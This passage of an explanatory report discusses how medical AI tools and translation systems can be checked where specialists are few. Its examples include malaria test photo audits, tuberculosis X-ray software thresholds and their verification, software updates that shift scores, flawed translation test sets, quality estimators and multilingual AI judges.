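Medical laboratories have long used external quality assessment to check their work. An organizer sends identical samples with known contents to many laboratories, which test them as usual and report the results. The organizer then tells each laboratory how its results compare with the correct answers and with those of the other laboratories.

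A health ministry could do the same with X-rays or written cases. If every clinic did worse this month, the supplier's model has probably changed. If only one did, that clinic may have an old version or a wrong setting. One team of experts could serve hundreds of clinics, because it would need to establish each answer only once. But digital test films bypass the clinic's own X-ray machine, so they cannot show whether it takes poor images. Staff may also take more care when they know they are handling a test case.

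Laboratories can avoid some of these problems by sending a sample of their real work to be rechecked. *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting* describes such a check for malaria rapid tests, which show a line on a strip if a drop of blood contains parasite proteins. In 2023, research assistants at health facilities in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda photographed the tests done during opening hours over four to six months. They sent the photographs to an outside panel and compared the panel's readings with the facilities' registers.

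The panel read photographs of more than 100,000 tests. *Characteristics of healthcare workers and health facilities associated with inaccurate recording* reports that agreement between the panel's readings and the registers ranged from 90.2% in Nigeria to 94.3% in Benin. The same photographs could be used to check an AI reader. *From test result to surveillance record*, a review of malaria data in Africa, suggests that such readers could help with remote quality checks, but finds the evidence too limited to call them a proven solution everywhere.

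### Record reviews and incident reports

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records from real use of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. The panel looked for problems such as hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. A random sample of this size has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of any error that affects 1 record in 490, but it could easily miss much rarer errors.

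A review of records also misses whatever clinicians did not write down, and its findings apply only to the version in use at the time. A clinic that changes its model or prompts needs a new review, though the new review can be smaller if it focuses on cases where the two versions give different advice.

Incident reports can reveal an error that no reviewer thought to look for. They cost little, but they cannot show how often errors occur. If reports double, the tool may be making twice as many mistakes, or a new manager may be encouraging staff to report them. Staff may also stay silent, as most health workers in Kano did about the model's errors.

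Patients can report an AI error only if they know AI was involved. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) reports that people screened for tuberculosis by software in Tanzania are not told about it and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. In Ghana, chatbots give health advice directly to the public, so there may be no health worker to notice a mistake. A clinic could at least tell patients that software read their test and give them a number to call if they get worse.

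### What does agreement with village health workers prove?

Most of these checks need a specialist at some point. A program might instead compare an AI system's results with the judgments of the community workers who already use it. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports high agreement between an AI-assisted system for tracking fevers in four Ugandan districts and Village Health Teams, local volunteers who provide basic health care.

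Suppose a system and the workers give the same yes-or-no answer in 95% of cases, and the workers are right in 85%. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the system's accuracy must be within 5 points of the workers', between 80% and 90%. High agreement shows that the system is about as accurate as the workers, but it doesn't show how accurate the workers are. It shows even less if the workers saw the system's answer before giving their own.

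The Ugandan registers in the malaria study suggest how large the workers' errors could be. Staff at health facilities recorded the same result as the outside panel for 90.9% of 37,137 tests. They wrongly recorded 7.3% of all tests as positive and about 1.9% as negative. They recorded a positive result for roughly one in six of the tests that the panel did not read as positive. Village Health Teams may be more or less accurate than facility staff.

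An accurate system should disagree with people who make this many errors. HealthPulse, the phone application used to take the photographs, can also read the tests, and *Are malaria rapid diagnostic test results stable over time* reports that it is 96.8% accurate. If it were that accurate in Uganda, it would disagree with the registers on at least 5.9% of tests. A system that agreed with the registers on 99% of tests could match the panel on at most 91.9%, because it would repeat most of the staff's mistakes. Medic (2025), a non-profit organization, announced a plan to give HealthPulse to community health workers in Kenya and Uganda for tracking fevers, so these figures matter beyond one pilot.

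A health worker and an AI system can both read a rapid test correctly and still be wrong about whether a child has malaria. *False-positive Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests are Prevalent Among Children* analyzed a survey of 7,754 Ugandan children under five. Rapid tests were positive for 18.3% of them, but microscopy found parasites in only 9.5%, so at least 48% of the positive rapid tests were not confirmed by microscopy. One reason is that parasite proteins can remain in the blood for weeks after treatment. Another is that microscopy misses some light infections. The unconfirmed share would probably be lower among sick children, since most of the children surveyed had not had a recent fever.

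Surveillance can tolerate some errors, because its main purpose is to notice when disease becomes more or less common. But errors at a steady rate make changes look smaller. With error rates like those in the Ugandan registers, a fall in the share of truly positive tests from 50% to 10% would appear as a fall from 57% to 25%.

A pilot could be much more informative if an outside panel read photographs of every test on which the system and the workers disagreed, along with a random sample of those on which they agreed. The disagreements would show whether the system or the workers are right more often, and the sample would reveal mistakes they share. If they agreed on 95% of 10,000 tests, the panel would read 500 disagreements and perhaps 300 agreements, less than a tenth of the total.

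### Who is responsible?

Rules for medical devices usually require the manufacturer to track problems and the national regulator to check that it does. This works poorly where the regulator has few staff or no authority over AI. Brown and Yamoah report that by 2024 only seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had formal AI regulation in effect. The African Union endorsed a continental strategy in July 2024, but its first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions and raising money. Most countries still rely on rules written for ordinary medical devices or for data protection. Brown and Yamoah find nothing in the Tanzanian or Zambian AI strategies that would hold anyone to account for the screening programs they describe.

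Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals cannot do all the monitoring. They want governments to consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring as a condition of deployment, with an independent body overseeing the suppliers. For the United States, they suggest the American College of Radiology, which already inspects and accredits imaging facilities. Many African countries would have to find or create such a body, and several countries that use the same software could share one.

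Until then, much of the responsibility falls on the ministries, charities and clinic chains that buy these systems. They can require by contract that the supplier give notice before every update and keep the old version available until the new one has passed a fixed set of cases. The supplier should not choose those cases or grade the results, since it benefits from a good score. Clinics can record faults and report incidents, but they should not have to find out for themselves that the supplier has changed the model.

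## How is tuberculosis screening checked without radiologists?

Tuberculosis screening is probably the best-developed example of validating medical AI without the usual expert. Programmes use software to read chest X-rays where there is no radiologist, and they can check its answers with a laboratory test. But they usually give this test only to the people the software flags.

### A score, a threshold and a laboratory test

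Software of this kind goes by the name of computer-aided detection, or CAD. A typical screening session works as follows:

1. A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray, often with a portable machine.
2. The software looks for patterns that suggest tuberculosis and gives the film a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product.
3. If the score is above a threshold that the programme has chosen, staff ask the person to cough up sputum, the mucus from the lungs.
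4. A laboratory machine tests the sputum for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. Most of the studies below used a test called Xpert.

A higher score means that tuberculosis is more likely, so a lower threshold catches more cases but sends more people for testing. The score is not a probability, though, and Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, report that only 12 of 421 Ugandans who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 had a positive sputum test.

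The sputum test is a good reference standard because it detects the bacteria themselves, so nobody has to interpret an X-ray, but it is imperfect. About 10% of the Ugandans asked for sputum could not or did not provide any. Of the 382 positive results, 81 were "trace" results, the faintest kind, which are harder to interpret. Growing the bacteria in culture can reveal infections that Xpert misses, but it takes weeks. None of these tests will find tuberculosis that is only outside the lungs.

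The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) recommended that computer-aided detection (CAD) "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers both screening, which looks for disease in people who have not sought care, and triage, which decides which patients at a clinic need further tests. It is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the experts behind the recommendation reviewed three products, each with its threshold set to catch 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases. At that setting, the products' specificity varied about as much as human readers' did, and the two ranges overlapped substantially.

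WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline. In June 2025 it approved six products after an independent evaluation, according to a notice reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). It still does not recommend CAD for children under 15, and it wants people who screen positive to have a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

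### The cases below the threshold

Suppose a programme uses software to screen 10,000 people, tests only the 1,500 it flags, and finds tuberculosis in 160. This is an extreme case of partial verification. The software flagged every known case, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%, as it would at any other threshold. Its specificity appears to be zero because everyone who tested negative had been flagged. Only the positive predictive value, 160 of 1,500 or about 11%, is correct.

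To correct this, the programme can test a random sample of the people the software cleared:

| | People | Tested | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 | 160 | 160 |
| Cleared | 8,500 | 425 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,925 | 162 | 200 |

The sample contains one in 20 of the people the software cleared, so the 2 cases found in it represent about 40 in the whole group. The software caught 160 of an estimated 200 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. It correctly cleared 8,460 of an estimated 9,800 people without tuberculosis, a specificity of about 86%.

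The estimate of 40 missed cases depends on only two people. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 5 to 144, so sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 97%. Even if no cases had been found in the sample, the software could still have missed up to 60, which would put sensitivity at 73%.

Narrowing the range takes many tests. If the programme tested 1,700 cleared people, more than it flagged and tested in total, and found 8 cases, sensitivity would probably lie between 67% and 90%. The programme finds one case for every nine tests of flagged people, but only one for every 212 tests of cleared people. A manager with a limited supply of tests will be tempted to use them all on flagged people, and then no one will know how many cases the programme misses.

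As with expert checks of an AI judge, the programme can run somewhat fewer tests by sampling more heavily where mistakes are most likely, here just below the threshold.

Another option is to use a statistical model to make up for missing sputum results. In the Kenyan survey behind *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, only 8,966 of 61,848 people with usable X-rays had sputum tests. The researchers used latent class analysis to combine the software's scores with human readings, symptoms and the available sputum results. With the threshold set for 95% sensitivity, they estimated a specificity of 83%. This method requires no extra tests, but the result depends on what the model assumes about people without sputum tests. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a study from rural South Africa, recommends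 ideally testing everyone's sputum in a pilot before a programme chooses its threshold.

### How many Ugandans with clear X-rays had tuberculosis?

Sung and colleagues came closer to this than most. Between June 2022 and March 2024, they screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms, in tents near health facilities and in busy places such as markets around Kampala. They used qXR software, whose maker recommends a threshold of 0.5, but for most of the study they asked for sputum from anyone who scored at least 0.1. They obtained 7,219 valid sputum results.

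The extra tests found cases that the usual threshold would have missed. Among people who scored between 0.1 and 0.19, 0.8% tested positive, compared with 23.7% of those who scored 0.9 or more. But 83% of participants scored below 0.1, and the researchers did not test them. For their main analysis, they assumed that 0.1% of this group would have tested positive, based on another Ugandan study that had offered everyone the test. They also tried 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence:

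| Assumed positive below 0.1 | Sensitivity at threshold 0.5 | Sensitivity at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 74.5% |

Specificity was about 95% at the higher threshold and 84% at the lower one under both assumptions. The lower threshold just about meets WHO's minimum of 90% sensitivity for a screening test under the lower assumption, but misses a quarter of all cases under the higher one. The lower assumption seems more plausible because people with nearly clear X-rays should have less tuberculosis than the average person, although the team deliberately worked in areas where they expected a lot of tuberculosis. Testing 3,000 low scorers at random would have helped show which assumption is right, because it should find about 3 cases under the lower assumption and 9 under the higher one.

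In earlier evaluations, the same software had a specificity of 62% or less at 90% sensitivity. Sung and colleagues explain that those studies counted only people with sputum results, who mostly had symptoms or abnormal X-rays. Leaving out the many healthy people with clear X-rays made the software look less specific than it would be in mass screening.

They also tested whether different groups should have different thresholds. Their rule was to offer a sputum test to anyone with at least a 2% chance of a positive result, which led to these thresholds:

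| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The threshold for older women is high because tuberculosis was four times as common in men, and because older people often had abnormal X-rays for other reasons, including old lung damage. These thresholds gave a sensitivity of 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity. When the researchers lowered the required probability to 1%, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

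The gain requires little extra work, because staff already record age and sex. But it may be smaller in practice, since the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people. It is also much smaller than the 15 points that depend on the untested group. And a programme would have to explain why an older woman who scored 0.8 would not get a test while a young man who scored 0.5 would.

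### Setting a threshold by what the laboratory can handle

Most programmes cannot run a study of 50,000 people before they start. Médecins Sans Frontières used a simpler method in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, where it screened people aged 15 and over from a truck with an X-ray machine. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe how the team chose and adjusted the threshold for a program called CAD4TB:

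1. Before introducing the software, they counted how many people the on-site radiologists sent for sputum tests. It was 224 of 641, or 35%.
2. They ran the same 641 films through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have sent the same number of people. They started at 25 to be cautious.
3. They worked out the most tests the laboratory could handle. It could take 30 samples a day from people flagged by the software, and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the limit was also about 35%.
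4. They monitored the share of people flagged and the share of tests that were positive, and moved the threshold when necessary.

| Threshold | People flagged | Positive among those tested | Cases among everyone screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (first two weeks) | 37.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 28 (next eight months) | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| 32 (July to October 2023) | 24.7% | 17.4% | 4.2% |

The first change, to 28, was necessary because the software was flagging more people than the laboratory could test, but the second was optional. Only 7 of 473 samples from people who scored 28 to 31 were positive, so raising the threshold to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 known cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340, or 26%.

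Overall, the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases. After the move to 32, cases fell from 4.9% to 4.2% of people screened, a bigger drop than losing 2% of cases would explain. The truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis, or the difference may be partly chance.

The software may have referred different people than the radiologists did, even though it matched their referral rate. The method doesn't require this match, since a programme without radiologists could start from the laboratory's limit, which gave nearly the same threshold here.

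The bigger weakness is again that not everyone who scored below the threshold was tested. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97% for thresholds of 28 and 32, but these figures count only people who scored above the threshold. Staff also took sputum from people with symptoms whatever their score, but they are not a random sample of low scorers. About 5,400 people scored below 28 while that was the threshold. If 0.3% of them had tuberculosis, the software detected 96% of cases in that period, but if 1% did, it detected only 88%.

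The researchers also interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials. Staff lost confidence when the software cleared a film that looked abnormal to them, and one rated their confidence at 70 out of 100. Some were glad that a radiologist could overrule it. They accepted that any screening method would miss some people and looked for a "sweet spot" between missing cases and overloading the laboratory. Staff worried particularly about slow results, because many residents move for work and might be gone before staff could reach them. They grew more confident as they saw the monitoring data and learned that they could change the threshold. The interviews ended in April 2023, so they do not show how staff felt about the later move to 32.

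### Does a threshold work in another place?

Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, compared seven products on X-rays from the same 3,901 adults, who had coughed for at least two weeks before coming to clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. With each product set to catch 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. At those rates, the worst product would send 691 of every 1,000 patients without tuberculosis for an unnecessary test, and the best would send 265. Three products (CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR) met the target of 70% specificity.

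Accuracy varied by country and type of patient. Setting a separate threshold for each population reduced these differences, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who previously had tuberculosis. The software may be worse at telling tuberculosis from other conditions in those groups, which a new threshold cannot fix.

These patients also had a persistent cough, and the software was triaging them. Community screening finds earlier disease, which is harder to see on an X-ray. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) pooled five South African community studies and compared 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not, as determined by both Xpert and culture. To catch 90% of cases, they had to set CAD4TB's threshold at 5, which gave a specificity of 44.9%. The Manila team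 used the same version of the software with thresholds of 25 to 32. Specificity may have been low partly because everyone in the comparison group had already screened positive for symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) measured what happens when an evaluator reuses a threshold on a different dataset without adjusting it. They studied four vision-language models, which compare an image with written descriptions such as "a chest x-ray showing pulmonary tuberculosis" and need no training on local films. Three had medical training, and the fourth, OpenCLIP, was a general model. For each model, they chose a threshold that caught 95% of the cases in 6,600 images from one public dataset, then applied it unchanged to four other sets of images, for 16 tests in all.

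Sensitivity stayed at 95% or above in only four tests:

| Model and new images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CheXficient, Montgomery | 96.6% | 86.3% |
| CheXficient, VinDr-CXR | 97.6% | 35.4% |
| OpenCLIP, Shenzhen | 97.6% | 4.3% |
| OpenCLIP, TBX11K validation | 96.0% | 2.6% |

OpenCLIP kept its sensitivity by flagging almost everyone. CheXficient did well on the Montgomery images, but everyone without tuberculosis in that set had a normal X-ray. On the VinDr-CXR images, which came from a collection included in its training data, CheXficient ruled out tuberculosis in only 1 of 210 patients with pneumonia and none of 73 with a lung tumour.

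In the other 12 tests, sensitivity was between 85% and 94%. Some of these shortfalls are small enough to be chance, so "four out of 16" overstates the loss of sensitivity. The change in specificity is more worrying. CheXficient's specificity was 17% on the images used to set the threshold and ranged from 16% to 86% on the new ones, largely because some datasets compare tuberculosis with healthy lungs and others include different diseases. A laboratory that planned for one specificity could receive several times as many samples as expected, or far fewer.

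The audit used the datasets' own labels, and those for VinDr-CXR record radiologists' readings without laboratory confirmation. None of the four models is among the products that WHO approved. The audit is therefore better evidence about moving thresholds than about the accuracy of the software that screening programmes use.

### Why can an update require a new threshold?

A new version of the software may score X-rays on a different scale, even if it ranks them no better or worse. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used stored X-rays from a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. The review *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 after a Lunit update. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, so 769 of every 1,000 people without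 tuberculosis would have needed a sputum test instead of 542. A new threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but specificity was then not significantly better than with the old version.

Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) warned in *CAD4TB software updates* that updates to CAD4TB require different thresholds. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, which used data from South Africa and Lesotho, also found that versions 6 and 7 needed very different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity.

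When scores rise, the programme soon notices because the laboratory gets too many samples. A fall in scores is more dangerous. The software would flag fewer people, and a larger share of them would test positive, so the programme would seem more efficient while missing more cases.

To prevent this, a programme can run the new version on stored X-rays with known sputum results and choose a new threshold before switching. The stored X-rays must include people whom the old version cleared, or nobody will know whether the new version is finding missed cases or raising false alarms when it flags such people. *Beyond overall accuracy* also advises programmes to lock the version they use, run the new one alongside it for a time, and plan how to return to the old one.

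### What makes tuberculosis easier to check?

The main advantage is having a physical test that is independent of the software. Xpert tests sputum and does not use the X-ray, so a rib or an old scar that misleads the software does not affect the Xpert result. Two AI models reading the same film could both make the same mistake. Whether someone has tuberculosis is also a yes-or-no question, and the answer arrives soon enough for a programme to learn from it. Staff can adjust how many people the software flags by changing the cut-off for its numerical score, without retraining it.

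The software and Xpert are not completely independent. Sung and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.28) between the software's scores and the amount of bacterial DNA in positive samples. People with early disease may have both a clear X-ray and too few bacteria for Xpert to detect. Both tests would miss these people, so the software's sensitivity measured against Xpert will probably be higher than its sensitivity to all tuberculosis in the lungs.

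The test is also cheap only compared with a panel of specialists. Scott and colleagues estimated that giving everyone an Xpert test would cost $4,698 for each patient found and started on treatment, while testing only flagged people would cost $2,207 to $3,745. Testing only flagged people had a lower diagnostic yield, at 40–59% compared with 65% for testing everyone.

Checking people whom screening has cleared may soon cost less. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announces new recommendations for simpler molecular tests, tongue swabs, which are easier to collect than sputum, and pooling, in which a laboratory mixes several people's sputum and tests it once. RTTNews' *New WHO Guidelines Promote Simple, Accessible TB Detection Tests* reports that the new tests cost less than half as much as many existing ones.

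Pooling seems especially suitable for people the software has cleared, because nearly every pool will be negative. In the earlier example, the programme could test its 425 samples in 85 pools of five. If the two cases were in different pools, it would retest those ten people individually, for a total of 95 tests. At that rate, it could check 1,700 people with about 380 tests, fewer than the 425 it originally needed to check 425 people. However, mixing dilutes each sample, and people with clear X-rays may have few bacteria to begin with, so pooling could miss cases. A programme would need to test some samples both individually and in pools before relying on pooled results.

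These checks don't cover other diseases that appear on a chest X-ray. When WHO reviewed the evidence for its 2021 recommendation, it noted as a drawback that the software could not detect other lung conditions, which a human reader might notice. If the software clears a person who has a lung tumour but not tuberculosis, its result is correct for tuberculosis, and a sputum test would not reveal the missed tumour.

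## How can language systems be checked when few speakers can grade them?

A tuberculosis programme can settle a doubtful X-ray with a laboratory test, but there is no equivalent test for a translation. A sentence can have many correct translations, so someone who reads both languages well has to judge each one. For many languages, developers can find only a few such people.

### Few raters and competing spellings

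For *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), volunteers translated sentences from a standard test set into Piedmontese, a regional language of northwestern Italy. Most of them were between 20 and 30 years old and mainly used Italian. The project did not reach older people, who are more likely to know Piedmontese. The volunteers used accent marks inconsistently, and some summarised lists or left out details.

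Inconsistent spelling affects automatic scores too. BLEU, the best-known score for translations, compares a system's output with a human reference translation and counts the words and short phrases they share. If the reference uses one accepted spelling and the system uses another, the system loses points for a correct word.

A reference can also be in the wrong variety of the language. One complaint from users of FLORES, a widely used collection of translated test sentences, is that its Moroccan Arabic is almost identical to Standard Arabic (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024, *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*). If so, a system that wrote natural Moroccan Arabic would score worse than one that wrote Standard Arabic.

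### Audits of training text and test sets

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 collections of text from five large datasets gathered automatically from the web. Each collection covered one language or language pair. A volunteer checked up to 100 random lines from each collection and marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. One line paired "organic peanut butter" with a row of unreadable symbols labelled as Kurdish.

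| Dataset | Correct, counting all languages equally | Correct, weighting languages by size | Languages with less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |

In 15 of the 205 collections, the volunteers found no correct sentence. The developers had not noticed, partly because they tested their data on larger languages. CCAligned's developers, for example, trained translation systems for six European languages and got good results.

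Some volunteers did not speak the language they were checking and relied on dictionaries and web searches. This works for obvious faults. For example, a volunteer could tell in under two minutes that 100 lines contained none of the right language. But a non-speaker cannot easily spot a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Kreutzer and colleagues also asked the volunteers to forgive small translation mistakes, so the true quality is probably lower than the table shows.

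Errors in a test set are harder to notice because they change the scores that developers use to find errors. Professional translators produced the FLORES sentences from English, and its makers accepted a language only if it scored at least 90% in a quality review. Abdulmumin and colleagues had native speakers correct the two public parts of the collection in four African languages:

| | Sentences corrected in the first part (of 997) | Sentences corrected in the second part (of 1,012) |
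|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 | 70 |
| Northern Sotho | 67 | 62 |
| Xitsonga | not reviewed | 83 |
| isiZulu | 190 | 226 |

The two parts of the Hausa set probably do not differ this much in quality. When reviewers corrected a sentence in the second part, they changed it about twice as much as in the first, which suggests that they fixed only the worst sentences in the second part and made many small corrections in the first. An error count therefore depends on how strict the reviewers are.

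Some of the errors were serious. The Hausa version translated the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood with words meaning "planned parents". A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean section implied that a girl called Nadia was both the baby and the patient. Several wrong Hausa words also matched Google Translate's output, so the reviewers suspected that some of the translations came from a machine. If so, the test gives higher scores to systems that make the same mistakes as that machine.

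In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker per language check the first 50 sentences of a newer version, FLORES+. The checkers found 34 correct translations in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and 1 in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Thirteen of the Jinghpaw translations lost the original meaning. In one, a sentence about police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement became a sentence about police telling people to organise houses that were blocking the way.

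A single checker can be too strict. The South Azerbaijani checker found spelling errors in 29 sentences and often objected to a missing invisible character between letters, although writers of the language vary in how they handle it. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports a similar check of the Yorùbá sentences, in which a linguist found inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks. But spelling differences cannot explain the Jinghpaw sentence about the police.

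### Estimating quality without a reference translation

Quality estimation predicts how a person would grade a translation. It has two inputs, the source sentence and the system's translation, and needs no reference. A typical estimator works as follows:

1. A language model that has read text in many languages converts each of the two sentences into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
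2. A smaller network combines the two lists into a score.
3. Developers train the estimator on translations that people have graded, usually from 0 to 100, until its scores are close to theirs.
4. The estimator then scores new translations that nobody has graded.

The score comes from a separate model, the estimator, rather than from the translation system's own confidence. Researchers test an estimator by comparing its scores with people's grades on translations it has not seen. They usually report the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the scores and grades rank the translations in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

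Correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. An estimator that scored every translation 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation. A clinic could use such an estimator to decide which translations to check first, but not whether they are good enough for patients.

*AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) describes AfriCOMET, an early metric of translation quality for African languages. Its underlying model was trained on African-language text, but so few people had graded translations into these languages that the metric was trained on grades for well-resourced ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.441 with human grades.

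For *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) then collected the missing grades. They had up to six systems translate 1,500 news sentences into each of 12 African languages. For each language, two native speakers with university degrees produced 6,600 grades. The team trained a new estimator, SSA-COMET, on about 50,000 of these grades plus the older ones.

They also tested it on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that was absent from both the training grades and the underlying model's training text. The table shows correlations with human grades when the estimators had no reference translation. The last column shows how well the two human raters agreed on a separate set of 300 translations.

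| | AfriCOMET | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Twi | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Wolof | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Yorùbá | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hausa | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Emakhuwa (unseen) | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

In the nine test languages with training grades, SSA-COMET and Gemini, a general language model, each had an average correlation of 0.62. SSA-COMET did much worse in Emakhuwa. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, it would agree with a human rater about which of two random translations is better 74% of the time in Twi but only 58% in Emakhuwa, compared with 50% by chance.

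Gemini would agree about 67% of the time in Emakhuwa. The comparison is not quite equal, because Gemini's prompt included five graded Emakhuwa translations that SSA-COMET did not have. But a developer checking a new language can collect five graded examples far more easily than several thousand.

This test leaves out the languages whose raters agreed least. Li, Wang and colleagues used isiZulu and Igbo only for training, because the correlation between the two raters was just 0.11 for isiZulu and 0.25 for Igbo. The results therefore do not show how well SSA-COMET works in isiZulu. The isiZulu raters may still have been careful. Systems translate into isiZulu fairly well, and when most translations deserve similar grades, small differences of opinion can change the ranking.

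The researchers also removed translations with a very high grade but little overlap with the reference, or the reverse. This removes some rating mistakes, but also good translations with unusual wording and bad ones that share many words with the reference. An estimator is likely to struggle with both kinds, so the correlations may be somewhat too high.

*AfriScience-MT* (2026) uses SSA-COMET as its main score for translations of scientific texts, including whole documents, although SSA-COMET was trained on single sentences of news.

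Newer estimators still depend on which languages people have graded. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs a shared task that compares evaluation systems submitted by research groups. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) conclude that linguistic diversity is challenging and that reference translations still help. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's entry, a version of the language model Gemma 3 fine-tuned on public WMT data.

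When no grades exist for a language, researchers can test quality estimators on translations that should be good. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) compares estimators by the scores they give to the human translations in FLORES-200, on the assumption that strong estimators should score them close to 1. An estimator that gave every sentence a perfect score would rank first, and one that correctly gave low scores to faulty Jinghpaw translations would rank lower. The paper treats high scores as necessary for reliability but not as proof of it. Even this more cautious assumption fails where the translations are bad, because a reliable estimator would give them low scores.

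### Why translating back is misleading

A developer who cannot read the target language can translate the output back into English and compare it with the original. This check, known as round-trip translation, requires no speakers of the language, but a system that leaves the English text untranslated can get a perfect score.

Suppose a developer asks a system to translate "Take one tablet twice a day" into Luo, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, and the system returns the English sentence unchanged. When asked to translate that output back into English, the system again leaves it unchanged. The result matches the original word for word, but a patient who reads only Luo cannot use the supposed translation. Using a different system to translate back would not help, because it would probably leave the English sentence unchanged too.

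Software that identifies languages can catch output that copies the entire source text, but it will miss subtler failures. The FLORES translation into isiZulu translated the name of Whitehall, a street in London, literally instead of keeping it. If a system did this and then restored the name when translating back into English, the developer would not know that isiZulu readers had seen something else. A good translation can also look bad if the system makes a mistake when translating it back.

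Taguchi and colleagues used back-translation more safely. A native speaker read each faulty Jinghpaw or Japanese sentence and wrote in English what it actually meant, so other researchers could see the garbled message about the protesters. But this requires a qualified speaker, and round-trip translation was supposed to avoid that requirement.

Even tests with reference translations can give some credit for copying. Taguchi and colleagues created fake translations that contained only the names from the English sentence and a repeated dummy word. These still scored above zero, because many FLORES+ sentences are full of names.

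### Do AI judges grade the same way in every language?

An AI judge that agrees with experts in English may not agree with them in another language. In the Rwandan study, four of the five judges gave scores further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda than in English. Researchers can check a judge's consistency without any speakers by giving it the same content in several languages.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, treated a model's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The average across languages was only about 0.3, according to the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The models included GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which are now old.

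A kappa of 0.3 can occur even when a judge gives the same verdict in two languages most of the time. Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct answers, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them. If a judge accepted 90% of the answers in each language and gave the same verdict on 87% of them, kappa would be about 0.28, because two unrelated judges who each accept 90% would agree on 82% by chance. Even so, a judge that accepts an answer in English and rejects it in Bengali has made a mistake in one of the two languages.

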